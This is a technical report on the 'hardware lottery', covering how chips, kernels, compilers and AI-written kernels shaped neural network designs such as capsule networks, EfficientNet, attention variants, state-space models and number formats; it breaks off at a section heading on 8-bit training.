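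Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google ran into this problem with a convolutional capsule model, which applies the same capsules across an image. It needed about a quarter of the FLOP and a sixteenth of the parameters of their ordinary convolutional network, according to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022). Yet it ran much more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used software frameworks, and ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes. Routing procedures that need less computation have since appeared, but *Learning with Capsules* points out that voting is slow too.

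Barham and Isard (2019) argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that unusual designs run inefficiently because frameworks depend on a small set of large, hand-tuned kernels. The operation used in capsule networks ran reasonably well on a CPU. On accelerators, the fastest approach they found was to build it from operations the frameworks already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary.

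They also tried compilers that generate kernels automatically. On an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, an hour of searching produced code that was still eight times too slow. In another test, the compiler Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one. That is quick for a single kernel, but a network can contain many, and researchers change their designs often. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) used the same compiler on parts of a capsule network and made training 2.2 times as fast.

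A program built from fast kernels can still be slow, because each kernel requires its data in a particular order in memory. Frameworks offered so few choices of order that programs had to keep rearranging data between kernels. These limits also held back programming languages. Barham and Isard wanted to let programmers refer to array dimensions by name instead of by position, but existing kernels could not easily support this, and nobody had much reason to write new ones because no popular framework used named dimensions.

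Capsule networks might not have succeeded even with better kernels. A comparison of FLOP and parameters is weak evidence of how accurate they would have become at larger sizes, and because they ran slowly, testing this took a lot of computing time.

### Moving software between chips

Even programs made of common operations can fail on a different chip. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, a newer framework from Google. For each framework, they chose the 20 most common functions in a large collection of Python code from GitHub, plus five random functions from each tenth of the popularity ranking. After removing duplicates and replacing functions without usable tests, they had 63 to 65 functions per framework.

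They then ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. In the table, a partial failure means only some of a function's tests failed.

| Framework | GPU: partial failures | GPU: complete failures | TPU: partial failures | TPU: complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

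Popular functions were no more likely to work than obscure ones. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's most common functions failed at least partially, compared with 44% of the whole sample. Across the frameworks, functions failed most often because nobody had written a kernel for them, or for some of their inputs, on that chip. Many PyTorch functions also failed because the TPU did not support a number format.

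All 43 PyTorch functions that worked on both chips were slower on the TPU than on the GPU, and 81% of them took more than 10 times as long. The largest slowdown was in a sorting function, which took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. In JAX, however, 92% of the functions that worked on both chips ran faster on the TPU.

JAX's results suggest that software caused much of PyTorch's problems on TPUs. Google designed JAX around XLA, a compiler that generates code for TPUs, whereas PyTorch's developers added XLA support later through a separate library. The comparison is imperfect because the sampled functions differ between frameworks, but the TPU could clearly run a wide range of functions well.

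The measured slowdowns probably overstate how much a real training run would slow down when moved to different hardware. Mince and colleagues timed small tests that finish quickly, so overhead such as moving data to the TPU, or recompiling code when the inputs change shape, makes up a large part of the measured time. In a run that repeats the same step for weeks, this overhead takes up a smaller share of the time. It does not affect the failure counts, but the study used framework versions from 2022 and early 2023, and the frameworks have changed a lot since then. The failure rates were almost the same on the T4 and the A100, a newer and much more powerful GPU.

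### Why fewer FLOP can take just as long

Some operations are slow on accelerators even with a good kernel. The best-documented example is the depthwise convolution, which designers adopted to reduce the arithmetic in neural networks for phones.

A convolutional layer stores several numbers, or channels, for each position in an image. In an ordinary convolution with C channels and filters of K by K positions, each output number combines all the channels and takes C × K² multiply-and-add operations. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, which takes K² operations per output number. A 1-by-1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position, which takes another C. With 128 channels and 3-by-3 filters, the two steps together take 137 operations per output number, compared with 1,152 for an ordinary convolution.

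Memory traffic goes the other way. The ordinary convolution reads and writes the image once, while the two-step version does so twice. Here are the times per output number on an H100 with 16-bit numbers and a batch large enough to make the traffic in weights negligible:

| | Ordinary convolution | Depthwise, then 1-by-1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2,304 | 274 |
| Bytes moved | 4 | 8 |
| FLOP per byte | 576 | 34 |
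| Arithmetic time (picoseconds) | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Transfer time (picoseconds) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Each version takes as long as the slower of its two times, so both take about equally long, although the second needs only an eighth of the arithmetic. The depthwise step on its own performs 4.5 FLOP per byte, regardless of the number of channels or images. The H100's memory bandwidth therefore limits this step to 15 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.5% of the chip's peak, and the matrix units are idle while it runs. A phone's processor has much less spare arithmetic capacity, so saving FLOP helps more there.

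*ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti with a phone processor by running small test networks on both. The networks differed in structure but performed the same number of FLOP.

| Change in design, at equal FLOP | GPU (batches per second) | Phone (images per second) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 group of channels to 8 | 2,451 → 634 | 40.0 → 27.8 |
| From 1 convolution to 4 in series | 2,446 → 752 | 40.2 → 38.4 |
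| From 1 convolution to 4 in parallel | 2,446 → 691 | 40.2 → 35.0 |
| From equal numbers of input and output channels to a ratio of 1:12 | 1,480 → 748 | 76.2 → 57.6 |

Splitting the channels into groups reduces the arithmetic per channel, so a network can have more channels for the same number of FLOPs, but it must then move more data. Splitting one convolution into four makes the GPU start more kernels and gives each one less to do in parallel. These results are for the narrowest layers tested; with four times as many channels, four convolutions in series ran only 20% slower than one, because each had enough work to occupy the chip.

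Complete networks varied in the same way. Among published designs with 560 to 590 million multiply-and-add operations per image, the fastest on the GPU was three times as fast as the slowest. On the phone, the fastest was only 1.6 times as fast as the slowest.

Libraries can also distort the comparison. Ma and colleagues studied a method that splits convolutions into smaller steps and removes 75% of the FLOP, yet makes a network slower on a GPU. They found that NVIDIA had specially optimised its cuDNN library for 3-by-3 convolutions, so the standard operation ran faster than its FLOP count suggested.

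### How the chip changed the winning design

Google found its EfficientNet family of image-recognition networks through an automated search for accurate designs that needed few FLOP. The networks relied heavily on depthwise convolutions. In 2021, Li, Tan and colleagues repeated the search but measured the time each candidate took on a TPU v3 and an NVIDIA V100 GPU (*Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*).

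With the same building blocks to choose from, the search at first found nothing better than the smallest EfficientNet with a simpler activation function, which is the function a layer applies to its results. It found a faster design only after the researchers added building blocks that suited the chips. One replaced a depthwise convolution and a neighbouring 1-by-1 convolution with a single ordinary convolution. Another rearranged the image into fewer positions with more channels, which makes fuller use of the chips' matrix units.

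The times below are for 128 images:

| Network | Accuracy | Multiply-adds per image (billion) | Operations per byte | TPU v3 (ms) | V100 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 0.39 | 19.7 | 13.4 | 38.1 |
| EfficientNet-X-B0 | 77.3% | 0.91 | 63.8 | 8.7 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 4.1 | 122.5 | 35.1 | 35.6 |

The newer EfficientNet-X-B0 needs 2.3 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B0 but performs them 3.6 times as fast on the TPU, so it finishes in about two-thirds of the time. ResNet-50, an older network made of ordinary convolutions, needs over ten times as many operations as EfficientNet-B0 but is still slightly faster on the GPU.

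The best design also differed between the two chips because of their software. The activation function swish improves accuracy but needs about four times as many FLOP as the usual one, ReLU. XLA could fuse swish with the convolution before it, so the TPU applied it without another memory access. The GPU software could do this only for ReLU. The search therefore selected ReLU throughout for the GPU, and swish in some layers for the TPU. It left swish out of the TPU's depthwise layers, where swish and the convolution would have competed for the same circuits outside the matrix unit.

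The larger networks in the family changed shape too. When Li and colleagues scaled up the design for speed as well as accuracy, they added layers faster and enlarged the input images more slowly than Google had with EfficientNet. Larger images create more intermediate data to move. The new family also gained more from better hardware. Moving from the TPU v2 to the TPU v3, which has three times the peak speed, made the new networks 1.9 times as fast on average and the original EfficientNets 1.5 times as fast.

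A company can also redesign the chip around the network. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) describes an automated search over chip designs and the software that runs on them. Its best designs delivered 6.4 times the TPU v3's performance per watt on EfficientNet and 2.7 times on BERT, a transformer. Part of each gain came from better software and from specialising in inference. The difference between the gains roughly indicates how much worse the TPU v3 suited EfficientNet, which is built on depthwise convolutions, than BERT.

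### Compilers

A compiler can spare researchers from writing kernels by hand. The XLA compiler takes the whole list of operations in a network and fuses neighbouring ones into a single kernel where it can. If a network scales a matrix, adds a vector to each row and applies an activation function, three separate kernels would each read and write the matrix. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, cutting memory traffic to a third.

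Triton, an open-source language based on Python, gives the programmer more control. The programmer describes what to do with a block of data, and the compiler handles the memory accesses and the coordination between parallel units. A researcher can therefore write a new operation without knowing in detail how a GPU works. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, also generates Triton code to fuse operations.

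Compilers work best when they know the shape of the data in advance. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta explain in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) that on TPUs and similar chips, inputs of varying length can force the software to recompile or to pad every input to the maximum length. Padding a 100-token text to 1,000 tokens wastes nine-tenths of the work. If a chip has no kernel for an operation, the software may send the data back to the CPU, which can add long delays.

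### AI systems that write kernels

A new accelerator needs kernels for the hundreds of operations in PyTorch before ordinary programs will run on it. Meta has this problem with MTIA, its own chip. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system that uses language models to write the missing kernels in a version of Triton.

TritorX gives a model a description of an operation and three example kernels. A checking program looks for invalid code and for kernels that just call an existing PyTorch function. The system then compiles the kernel, runs it on the chip and compares the results with a CPU's. If anything fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to 15 times in each of three attempts. The models learned most of the chip's peculiarities from these messages. An early approach that put the hardware's requirements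 in the prompt took a lot of manual work, partly because the documentation was incomplete.

The system produced kernels that passed every test for 481 of 568 operations, or 84.7%. This total combines several runs, and a single run with the better of the two open models succeeded on 72%. With 200 chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours. Success ranged from 96% for operations that only rearrange data to about 71% for those specific to deep learning. One run on a simulated future chip reached 73%, so engineers could begin this work before the chip exists.

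Meta had already removed 61 operations from PyTorch's test list, some of them because MTIA does not support complex numbers. Coverage of the full list was 76%. When Hammond and colleagues took the operations from four complete models and tested the kernels on real inputs, between 80% and 87% worked. TritorX did not optimize its kernels for speed.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that its best AI-written kernels for 235 problems ran on average 11.2 times as fast on NVIDIA's B200 as code from torch.compile in its default mode. The first 2% of the candidates the system tested produced 81% of the total improvement, so most of the gain took little search. Kernels for the backward pass, which training needs, scored somewhat lower than those for the forward pass.

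A whole network speeds up by less than its kernels do. If the improved kernels accounted for half of the running time, making them 11.2 times as fast would make the network 1.8 times as fast. A researcher with an unusual operation may gain more, because that operation may take up nearly all of the running time. Capsule networks were such a case, and a system like this would probably have solved much of Barham and Isard's problem within days.

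AI-written kernels weaken the part of the hardware lottery that comes from software. Hand-tuning used to be scarce, so engineers reserved it for operations that were already popular, which put new ideas at a disadvantage. The evidence so far comes from easier cases than a new chip from a small company, which needs kernels that are both correct and fast and has far less public code for a model to learn from. TritorX wrote correct but untuned kernels for an unfamiliar chip, and *CompoundingKernel* wrote fast ones for a chip from the market leader.

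### Limits in the silicon

On an H100, any operation other than matrix multiplication can use only about an eighth of the peak 16-bit speed, and better kernels cannot raise this limit because it is set by the chip's circuits. Software can imitate some missing features, but this takes extra operations. For example, a chip without complex numbers can store each one as two ordinary numbers, but multiplying two complex numbers then takes four multiplications and two additions.

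Limits on memory traffic are less rigid because a kernel can sometimes avoid the traffic. If one kernel performs both the depthwise and the 1-by-1 convolution and keeps the intermediate result on the chip, the intensity in the example above doubles from 34 to 68 FLOP per byte. That would halve the time, but the chip would still spend most of the remaining time waiting for memory. A kernel also cannot remove a recurrent network's dependence on its previous state.

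Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, writing on Computer Architecture Today, want chip makers to add more general circuits to their successful designs, as NVIDIA did when it made graphics chips programmable. They concede that this is the hardest route, because few people use hardware that lacks software support and few write software for hardware that nobody uses. General circuits also take up chip space that could hold matrix units, which speed up the networks customers already run.

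Most researchers instead rewrite their ideas as matrix multiplications, as NVIDIA's engineers did with convolutions in cuDNN. This often requires extra arithmetic but can still be faster on an accelerator. EfficientNet-X, for example, performs more than twice as many operations as EfficientNet but runs in less time.

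## How limited memory bandwidth reshaped attention

Attention suits accelerators during training and prefill, but during decode the chip has to reread the KV cache for every new token. Most developers have kept attention and reduced this memory traffic. Others have replaced some or all of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which don't need a growing cache.

### Why larger batches do not help

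Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how much memory access attention needs per arithmetic operation during decode. For b texts of n tokens each, in a model with vectors of d numbers, the ratio is roughly proportional to

n/d + 1/b

The 1/b term comes from reading the weights and shrinks as the batch grows. Batching does not change the n/d term, because that term comes from reading each text's own keys and values.

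In large models, the weights of ordinary layers therefore account for little of the decode time. In *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026) profiled OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on an H100. At a batch size of 32, the multiplications that produce queries, keys and values and combine the heads' results took less than 5% of decode time. Attention itself and the model's expert layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, took most of the rest.

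Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaMoSys3.5D* that decode also leaves most of a systolic array idle. In standard attention, each head compares a single query with its cached keys, so it uses only one row of a 128-row array.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Shazeer's solution was multi-query attention. Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. With h heads, this shrinks the cache by a factor of h, but the chip makes as many comparisons between queries and keys as before.

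He tested this on an English-to-German translation model with eight heads and 211 million parameters, widening other layers to make up for the parameters he removed. The decoder's time per token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training time barely changed. The decoder became twelve times faster with a cache eight times smaller, so less memory traffic cannot be the only cause. The BLEU score on the development set fell from 26.7 to 26.5. A model with a single head, which has an equally small cache, scored 25.8, so the separate queries preserved most of the benefit of having several heads.

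Larger models usually use a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share keys and values. *GQA* (2023) found that going from one shared set to eight slowed inference only slightly, but each further increase slowed it more.

Sharing raises arithmetic intensity because the chip uses each number it reads for several queries. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, derive a general formula for long texts and 16-bit numbers:

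arithmetic intensity ≈ 2 × query heads per key-value head / m

Here m is 2 if the cache stores keys and values separately, and 1 if one stored vector serves as both. Standard attention performs 1 FLOP per byte, attention with heads in groups of eight performs 8, and multi-query attention with 128 heads performs 128. An H100 needs about 295 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak 16-bit throughput.

Sharing keys and values between heads also makes attention harder to split between GPUs. Tensor parallelism normally gives each GPU some of the heads. If all the heads use the same keys and values, every GPU needs a full copy of the cache, so adding GPUs does not reduce how much of the cache each one reads. To avoid copies, a model needs at least as many key-value heads as GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B both have eight, enough for a server with eight GPUs.

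### DeepSeek's latent attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024. For each token, a layer compresses all the heads' keys and values into one short vector, called the latent, and caches only that. Each head has its own matrix for turning the latent back into a key, so different heads can still attend to different information.

Restoring thousands of keys at every step would take a great deal of arithmetic, but the model can avoid it by rearranging the dot product with the query q:

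q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

The chip transforms the one new query and compares it directly with the cached latents. For the values, it computes a weighted sum of the latents and then transforms the result once.

For each token, every layer of DeepSeek-V3 stores a latent of 512 numbers and another 64 that encode the token's position. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, this comes to 70,272 bytes per token. If each of the 128 heads in a layer stored a key and a value of 128 numbers each, the cache would be 57 times as large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with two that use grouped-query attention. For contrast, this report adds Llama 2 13B, in which each head stores its own keys and values.

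| Model | Type of attention | Cache per token (KB) | Cache for 8,192 tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Standard | 819 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 328 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 | 0.6 |

The smaller cache requires more arithmetic, because each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of 128. At 16 bits, the arithmetic intensity is about 242 FLOP per byte. DeepSeek trained the model on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A computation needs 295 FLOP per byte to be compute-bound on the H800, so latent attention uses most of the chip's arithmetic capacity but is still limited by memory bandwidth.

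DeepSeek's latent attention has the same problem as multi-query attention when several GPUs split the heads. With eight GPUs, each GPU reads every latent but uses it for only 16 heads, so the arithmetic intensity falls to about 30. Zadouri and colleagues split the latent into two parts, each serving half of the heads, so that GPUs can divide the cache between them. In a model with 1.47 billion parameters, this version scored 60.0% on a set of standard tasks, compared with 59.1% for DeepSeek's design. It also delivered up to twice the throughput in serving tests.

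### Matching attention to the chip

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, argues that designers had focused too much on shrinking the cache and ignored the extra arithmetic. In StepFun's Step-3 model, 64 query heads share one key and one value of 256 numbers each. Its cache is only about 10% smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, but its attention needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic.

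With an 8-bit cache, attention performs 128 FLOP per byte read in Step-3, 512 in DeepSeek-V3 and 32 in Qwen3 235B, which uses grouped-query attention. The table compares these intensities with the balance points of four chips, the intensities at which reading and arithmetic take equally long. The costs in the table are StepFun's estimates for the attention layers, in dollars per million tokens generated with 32,000 tokens of context.

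| Chip | Balance point (FLOP per byte) | DeepSeek-V3 (512) | Step-3 (128) | Qwen3 235B (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 74 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| NVIDIA A800 | 156 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 175 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| NVIDIA H800 | 591 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

If a model's intensity is far above the balance point, the memory is idle while the chip does arithmetic. On an H20, DeepSeek-V3's attention takes about 2 milliseconds of arithmetic per token but only 0.3 milliseconds of reading. If the intensity is far below the balance point, the arithmetic units are idle while the chip reads memory. Qwen3 on an H800 takes 0.9 milliseconds to read its cache and 0.05 to do the arithmetic. Step-3 on an A800 is close to balanced, with 0.5 milliseconds of reading and 0.4 of arithmetic.

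These costs assume that chips run at their theoretical peaks, and StepFun had to guess the rental price of the 910B. StepFun's measurements still support the ranking. For 256 texts of 32,000 tokens on four H20s, one attention layer took 1.5 milliseconds in Step-3, 3.0 in Qwen3 and 4.8 in DeepSeek-V3. On H800s the times were 0.8, 1.4 and 1.1 milliseconds. StepFun did not train the three kinds of attention in otherwise identical models, so its figures don't show whether the cheaper design is also less accurate.

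StepFun kept the arithmetic intensity below most chips' balance points to leave room for methods that raise it. One is multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks the predictions together. The queries for all these tokens use the same cache, so checking two tokens at once doubles the intensity. On an H800, Qwen3's attention could check the second token in almost no extra time, but DeepSeek-V3's attention has little spare arithmetic capacity on that chip. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) calculates that a second query per step raises DeepSeek-V3's attention throughput by only 22%.

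Meng and Pan's design lets the operator choose the arithmetic intensity after training. Groups of heads share the matrices that restore keys and values from the latent. The operator can cache the latents, as DeepSeek does, on a chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity, or cache each group's restored keys and values on a chip with relatively fast memory. The second option takes less arithmetic and is easy to divide between GPUs. Both give the same output, apart from rounding.

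Meng and Pan tested this on a converted version of DeepSeek-V3.1 with eight H20-3e GPUs, whose balance point is only 31 FLOP per byte at 16 bits. Caching the restored keys and values raised throughput by 22 to 35%. The conversion needed no retraining, and the average score on eight tasks barely changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05. Models that they trained from scratch with shared matrices came much closer to the original design.

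### FlashAttention

Training and prefill have a different memory problem, caused by intermediate results. Software used to compute attention with separate kernels. One multiplied the queries by the keys and wrote the scores to HBM, another read them back to apply the softmax, and a third read the resulting weights to combine the values. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one head's 67 million scores take up 134 MB at 16 bits each, compared with about 6 MB for its queries, keys and values together.

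*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined these steps in one kernel that never writes the scores to HBM. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into on-chip memory, computes their contribution to the output, and moves on to the next block.

The softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on the sum over a whole row of scores. The kernel therefore keeps three running results for each query:

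- m, the largest score so far
- ℓ, the sum of e^(score − m)
- o, the sum of the values, each multiplied by its e^(score − m)

When a block contains a larger score m′, the kernel multiplies ℓ and o by e^(m − m′) before adding the new terms. After the last block, o/ℓ exactly equals the standard method's output. The kernel recomputes the attention weights for the backward pass because that is faster than reading them from HBM.

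Dao and colleagues measured both methods on an A100 with attention layers the size of those in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model:

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does more arithmetic than standard attention but is almost six times as fast. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length, so developers could train on longer texts without changing their models.

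FlashAttention made the alternatives to standard attention less attractive by computing exact attention much faster. Researchers had proposed many approximations whose arithmetic grew more slowly with text length, but Dao and colleagues note that many of them ran no faster in practice, because their designers had counted FLOP and ignored memory access. In the tests, FlashAttention was faster than every approximate method on texts of up to 512 tokens, and some approximations became faster only beyond about 1,000.

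Later versions adapted the method to newer chips. FlashAttention-2 spread the work over more of the GPU by dividing it along the text, and FlashAttention-3 overlapped different kinds of work on the H100 and added 8-bit arithmetic. By the time of Blackwell, the bottleneck had moved, because NVIDIA had doubled the tensor cores' speed per cycle but had not sped up the circuits that compute the exponentials in the softmax. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculate that for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, one of the B200's multiprocessors spends 1,024 clock cycles on matrix multiplication and another 1,024 on exponentials. On the H100, the matrix multiplication would take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024.

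FlashAttention-4 therefore computes some exponentials with polynomials on the ordinary arithmetic circuits and skips rescaling steps that make no real difference. It reaches 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. NVIDIA has since doubled the rate of exponentials in the B300. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improves on FlashAttention-4 by another 7.3% on average, partly by subtracting a fixed number from the scores instead of tracking the largest one.

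The speed of an attention kernel depends on the details of each chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the best block size varies with the amount of on-chip memory, and that GPUs older than the H100 cannot use FlashAttention-3's 8-bit mode. Some of the H100's matrix instructions do not run on Blackwell. Engineers have repeatedly adapted standard attention to new chips because so many people use it, but a less popular design may have no one to do this work. Automation could narrow that gap. *AVO* (2026), for example, uses AI agents to search for faster attention kernels.

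FlashAttention helps much less during decoding. However well the kernel arranges the work, the chip still has to read every cached key and value at least once per token, so only a smaller cache or a different kind of layer can reduce this memory traffic.

### Recurrent layers as matrix multiplications

Recurrent layers avoid the growing cache, but the nonlinear updates in LSTMs made training slow. Linear-attention and state-space models, two closely related families, make the update linear:

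state at t = a(t) × state at t − 1 + key(t) × value(t)

The product of a key and a value is a small matrix, and the layer's output is the current query multiplied by the state. The factor a(t), between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the layer forgets. Because the update is linear, it is possible to write out the output at every position directly in terms of the earlier inputs:

output = (L ∘ QKᵀ) V

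L is a matrix of forgetting factors, with zeros for later tokens, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. This is attention without the softmax, so tensor cores can compute it.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mamba-2, a state-space model from 2024, used this equivalence. Mamba-2 splits the text into chunks, applies the matrix form within each chunk, and passes the state from one chunk to the next. The amount of arithmetic then grows in proportion to the length of the text, and most of it is matrix multiplication.

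In the first Mamba, different parts of the state could fade at different rates. Mamba-2 uses a single rate for all of a head's state, which suits tensor cores and speeds up training. According to Lahoti and colleagues, this change made Mamba-2 less expressive, and worse than the first Mamba when the two are equally efficient at inference.

One test of expressiveness is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. To solve it, a model has to flip its state each time a one appears. Mamba-2's state can only decay, so the model did no better than guessing, although even a one-layer LSTM can solve the task. Mamba-3 solves it by letting the state rotate as well as decay. It applies the rotations to the queries and keys, so the calculation still consists of matrix multiplications.

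These layers still use chips poorly during decode. Updating the state takes about 2.5 FLOP per byte, and a larger batch does not raise this ratio because each text has its own state. Mamba-3 has an optional multi-input version that uses the idle arithmetic units by adding several key-value products to the state at each step instead of one. With four products, it performs up to four times the arithmetic on a state of the same size. On an H100, a decode step takes 0.179 milliseconds, compared with 0.156 for ordinary Mamba-3 and 0.203 for Mamba-2. This version still performs only about 8 FLOP per byte, and its training kernels take twice as long.

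### Recurrent, hybrid and attention models compared

Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, so training compute was roughly equal. Gated DeltaNet is a linear-attention model. The hybrid has five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer.

| Model | Average on standard tasks | Finding facts in web pages | Finding facts in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
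| Transformer | 55.4% | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7% | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8% | 32.7% | 28.3% |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4% | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 57.6% | 36.3% | 29.3% |
| Hybrid with Mamba-3 | | 58.5% | 65.9% |

On standard tasks, the recurrent models did at least as well as the transformer, which fits the earlier finding that xLSTMs beat transformers at equal compute. They did much worse on tasks that require finding a particular fact in a text, because a recurrent model has a fixed-size state and must discard information before it receives the question. The hybrid did better than the transformer on both retrieval tasks.

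Each training run used about 10^21 FLOP by the 6N rule, hundreds of thousands of times less than the largest known runs, and texts of only 2,048 tokens. But larger models exist. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) lists Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Hunyuan-TurboS among the hybrids, and Lahoti and colleagues describe large hybrids as matching pure transformers while being much more efficient.

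The speed advantage depends on how much text the model generates. Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-3 with Llama 3.2 1B, a somewhat smaller transformer running on optimised software. At 4,096 tokens, the transformer finished prefill in half the time. For prefill and decode together, the two models took about the same time at 512 tokens, but Mamba-3 was seven times as fast at 16,384 tokens.

There are theoretical reasons to keep some full-attention layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* analyses a task in which each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. For this task, even exponentially many linear-attention layers can replace very few full-attention layers. Which layers keep full attention also matters. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), which converts existing transformers into hybrids, notes that replacing critical layers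 can degrade performance even if the number of full-attention layers stays the same.

A hybrid's remaining attention layers can still dominate memory traffic. MiniMax-M1 has 70 linear-attention layers and 10 grouped-query ones. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* calculates that those 10 layers need a larger cache than all 61 of Step-3's, or about 41 KB per token compared with 31 KB by its figures. But the calculation uses 16-bit storage for MiniMax-M1's cache, the developer's official setting, and 8-bit storage for Step-3's. At 8 bits, MiniMax-M1's cache would take only about 20 KB per token. Its linear layers would still add about 0.6 GB of memory traffic to every step, so its total traffic would be lower than Step-3's only for texts longer than about 55,000 tokens.

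## Number formats and sparsity patterns built into chips

Storing each number in fewer bits cuts memory traffic in every kind of layer and speeds up arithmetic. Over the past decade, chip makers have added progressively narrower number formats, and developers have learned to train models in most of them. Since 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have also been able to skip some of the zeros in a weight matrix, but few developers of large models use this feature.

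### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the digits:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

More exponent bits widen the range of values, and more mantissa bits make the steps between values finer. These are the main formats in use:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Step just above 1 |
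|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10^38 | 1 × 10^-45 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6 × 10^-8 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10^38 | 1 × 10^-38 | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00002 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Training in 16 bits

Until 2017 developers mostly trained models in FP32. NVIDIA's first tensor cores took FP16 inputs, and *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train with them. The main difficulty was that many gradients, the corrections that backpropagation computes, are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero.

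Loss scaling lets some networks train in FP16 when they otherwise couldn't. The software multiplies the loss, or measured error, by a constant before backpropagation, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor, and divides the gradients by that constant before adjusting the weights. One object-detection network failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling, but reached 77.1% accuracy with a factor of 8, compared with 76.9% in FP32. A factor that is too large makes gradients overflow, so current frameworks adjust it automatically. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* says that turning this on usually takes a single setting or a few lines of code.

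FP16 can also lose updates to the weights, because a weight stays the same if the change is smaller than about 1/2,000 of its value, and most changes during training are tiny. The software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, updates that copy, and makes a new FP16 copy from it for each step. Narang and colleagues report a relative accuracy loss of 80% for a speech model trained without the master copy. Tensor cores can also add up their products in FP32, which some models needed to match the accuracy of FP32 training.

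BF16, which Google developed, makes loss scaling unnecessary because it has as many exponent bits as FP32. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, used it to train networks for images, speech, translation and recommendations. The networks matched FP32 results in the same number of training steps and with the same training settings. The experiments emulated BF16 on FP32 hardware, so they measured accuracy, not speed. BF16 rounds eight times as coarsely as FP16, so these networks evidently tolerated coarse rounding better than a narrow range. They still needed the FP32 master copy of the weights.

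### Training in 8 bits

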